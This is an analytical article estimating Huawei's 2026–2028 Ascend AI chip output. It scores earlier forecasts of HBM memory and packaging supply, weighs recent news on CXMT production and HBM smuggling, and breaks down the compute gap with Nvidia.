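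The 910Bs that Huawei made in 2024 may explain the disagreement about the stockpile. Epoch AI deducts only the stacks used in chips made from late 2024 onward. If the 13 million stacks also had to supply all the chips Huawei made earlier that year, then by SemiAnalysis's chip counts, only enough would remain for about 60,000 910Cs in 2026. That would fit SemiAnalysis's expectation that foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025.

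### Scoring old forecasts

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), published by the research firm Creative Strategies, reviews forecasts from 2023 and 2024 by that firm and others. It separates outcomes from current sales rates and from revised forecasts. A revised forecast shows that expectations have changed, but only an outcome can prove the original forecast wrong.

One of the largest misses was another firm's August 2023 forecast that the industry's CoWoS packaging capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. By January 2025, a newer model projected that TSMC alone would pass 80,000 by the fourth quarter, which Bajarin calculates is 2.7 to 3.2 times the earlier forecast.

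That comparison exaggerates the error in the 2023 forecast, because the forecast that replaced it was too high. Later reports put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. Relative to the midpoint of that range, the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, and the newer one was too high by at least 14%.

The forecasters of 2023 also saw little chance that CoWoS would remain a meaningful bottleneck after 2024, and this forecast was more accurate. Epoch AI's figures suggest that packaging stopped being the main limit in the spring of 2025, only a few months later than they expected. They underestimated capacity by more than half, but they also underestimated demand, so the errors partly cancelled out. Bajarin attributes the capacity error to designs with several dies arriving sooner than analysts expected. The forecast looks less accurate if any scarcity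 counts as a bottleneck, since TSMC still described packaging as tight in July 2026.

Bajarin compares forecasts with actual results, including one for the 2024 memory market. Forecasters expected about $130 billion of sales, but the industry sold $165 billion, 27% more. They had treated memory as a business recovering from a slump and didn't foresee how much of it AI would need.

Huawei hasn't published its 2026 output, so most of SemiAnalysis's forecast can be scored only provisionally. The prediction that HBM would limit production has the best support. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (September 2026) reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Its sources blamed the cost of HBM. The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the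 year to over 110,000.

The 950PR's price rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to over 80,000, a faster increase than the 910C's. If the 950PR has no HBM, an HBM shortage can't have raised its cost directly. Higher prices for ordinary memory could explain the increase, and so could demand from customers who wanted a 950DT but settled for a 950PR.

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a proprietary form of HBM, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's view that the chip uses something closer to phone memory. The quantities support Epoch AI's view, because at an 80% packaging yield, 750,000 950PRs would need 120 million gigabytes of memory, about three and a half times CXMT's implied HBM output for the year.

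The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips was conditional on Huawei getting no more foreign HBM. Huawei did get some, so a higher total doesn't refute the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips from domestic HBM alone is close to the forecast, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's own figures for CXMT's wafers.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI expects the total to nearly double, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but only 750,000 of the 2026 chips have HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. So the prediction holds for chips with HBM, even though the stockpile and smuggling helped production.

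Three other parts of the forecast did worse:

- The foreign HBM probably lasted into 2026, if Epoch AI's accounting is right.
- SemiAnalysis believed that publicity had stopped the smuggling through CoAsia and Faraday, though it allowed for other routes. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that some Chinese companies were still getting foreign HBM through third countries.
- SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR around it anyway, mainly for prefill.

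The last of these caused the largest error in the chip count. The model did not allow for such a chip, so better estimates of yields or wafers would not have fixed the error.

### News since September 2026

In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was already making small quantities. SemiAnalysis had predicted in 2025 that CXMT would probably make HBM3E in 2026, and that part of its forecast appears to have held. However, one of Reuters' sources said that in tests the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

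The news hardly affects Huawei's 2026 total, because memory wafers that CXMT starts in December will be in finished accelerators around May 2027, after a five-month lag. For 2027, the effect depends on what the reported yield of 20% to 30% covers. If it covers the whole process, it is about the same as the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3, and better than they expected for more advanced types. If it covers only the memory dies, and 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, the overall yield is 14% to 21%, and CXMT would get 16% to 44% fewer good stacks per wafer than at 25%.

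News about smuggling affects the estimate sooner. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarised an investigation by The Information. Smugglers attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data-centre use, because US rules classify such a package by its processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. A Shenzhen broker said one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

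If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 GB, $4,000 is $111 to $167 per gigabyte, or 7 to 11 times Epoch AI's $15. The older price fits Epoch AI's assumption quite well, since 24 GB at $15 per gigabyte comes to $360. The 2025 estimate is therefore still reasonable, but the 2026 estimate may be too high. If the distributors earned all their extra 2026 revenue at the new price, that revenue would have bought enough HBM for only 7,000 to 11,000 chips instead of 80,000. This is an extreme case, because prices rose during the year and distributors probably receive less than the final buyer pays.

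The smugglers' price also suggests how much Huawei gains from more HBM. A 950DT has four stacks, so at an 80% packaging yield each working chip uses five on average. At $4,000 each, those five stacks cost $20,000, and the finished card sells for over $37,000. Huawei or its customers could pay the smugglers' price and still have over $17,000 per card for everything else.

According to The Information, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and has told some that its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. This would change the model's structure, because HBM could reach Huawei through buyers that Epoch AI doesn't track. Every million extra 24 GB stacks would allow 200,000 more 950DTs. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many stacks arrive this way. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the investigation relies on anonymous dealers and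 gives no shipment volumes.

Huawei has also moved up the launch of new chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version is three quarters early and that Huawei admits it can't meet demand. An earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of HBM, and it could even lower the 2026 chip count if Huawei saves smuggled HBM for the 960DT instead of using it in 950DTs.

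| News | Kind of change | Effect on Epoch AI's 1.5 million for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT starts making HBM3E | Parameter | None, because of the lag |
| Smuggled HBM3E costs $4,000 a unit | Parameter | Up to 73,000 fewer |
| Customers find their own HBM | Structure | 200,000 more per million stacks |
| 960DT launches in early 2027 | Structure | Up to 80,000 fewer |

The second and fourth rows overlap because both reduce the same 80,000 chips. Without a large new supply from customers, the total would stay between about 1.4 and 1.5 million.

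A delay to the 950DT could matter more than any of this. Huawei planned to release it in the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI counts 320,000 of them in 2026. If Huawei finished only half of those by the end of December, the 2026 total would fall by 160,000 and the remaining chips would appear in 2027.

The higher price also changes Epoch AI's comparison of memory bandwidth per dollar. Assuming $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI found that the two chips might be equal. At $37,255, the 950DT offers a little more than half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

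### Huawei's gap with Nvidia

The same method can explain a change between two years of one forecast. In Epoch AI's comparison using only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead in total arithmetic roughly halves between 2026 and 2028. Its lead in usable HBM falls from 73× to 11×, which outweighs the growth in its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte from 2.7× to 9×.

These factors multiply, so an analyst can use logarithms to divide the gap without having to choose an order:

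memory's share of the gap = ln(73) ÷ (ln(73) + ln(2.7)) = 81%

The same calculation for 2028 gives 52%, so scarce memory accounts for about half of Huawei's disadvantage that year, down from about four-fifths in 2026. The 2028 figure depends on Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, which aren't final. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB of memory per chip. If Nvidia chose 192 GB and kept the same speed, Rubin Ultra would have a third more computing power per gigabyte, and more of Huawei's disadvantage would come from its slower chips.

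Epoch AI also tested whether smuggling could close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still only 11% of Nvidia's output.

The test is deliberately extreme, because the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. That implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes, more than 60% of the world's estimated HBM demand in 2026. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the same memory would cost $300 billion to $440 billion. Smugglers could hardly move that much memory by courier, and the three big suppliers would notice it was missing.

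Expanding domestic production would help Huawei more than any plausible amount of smuggling, but the gains would come slowly. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. By a rough calculation, Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.
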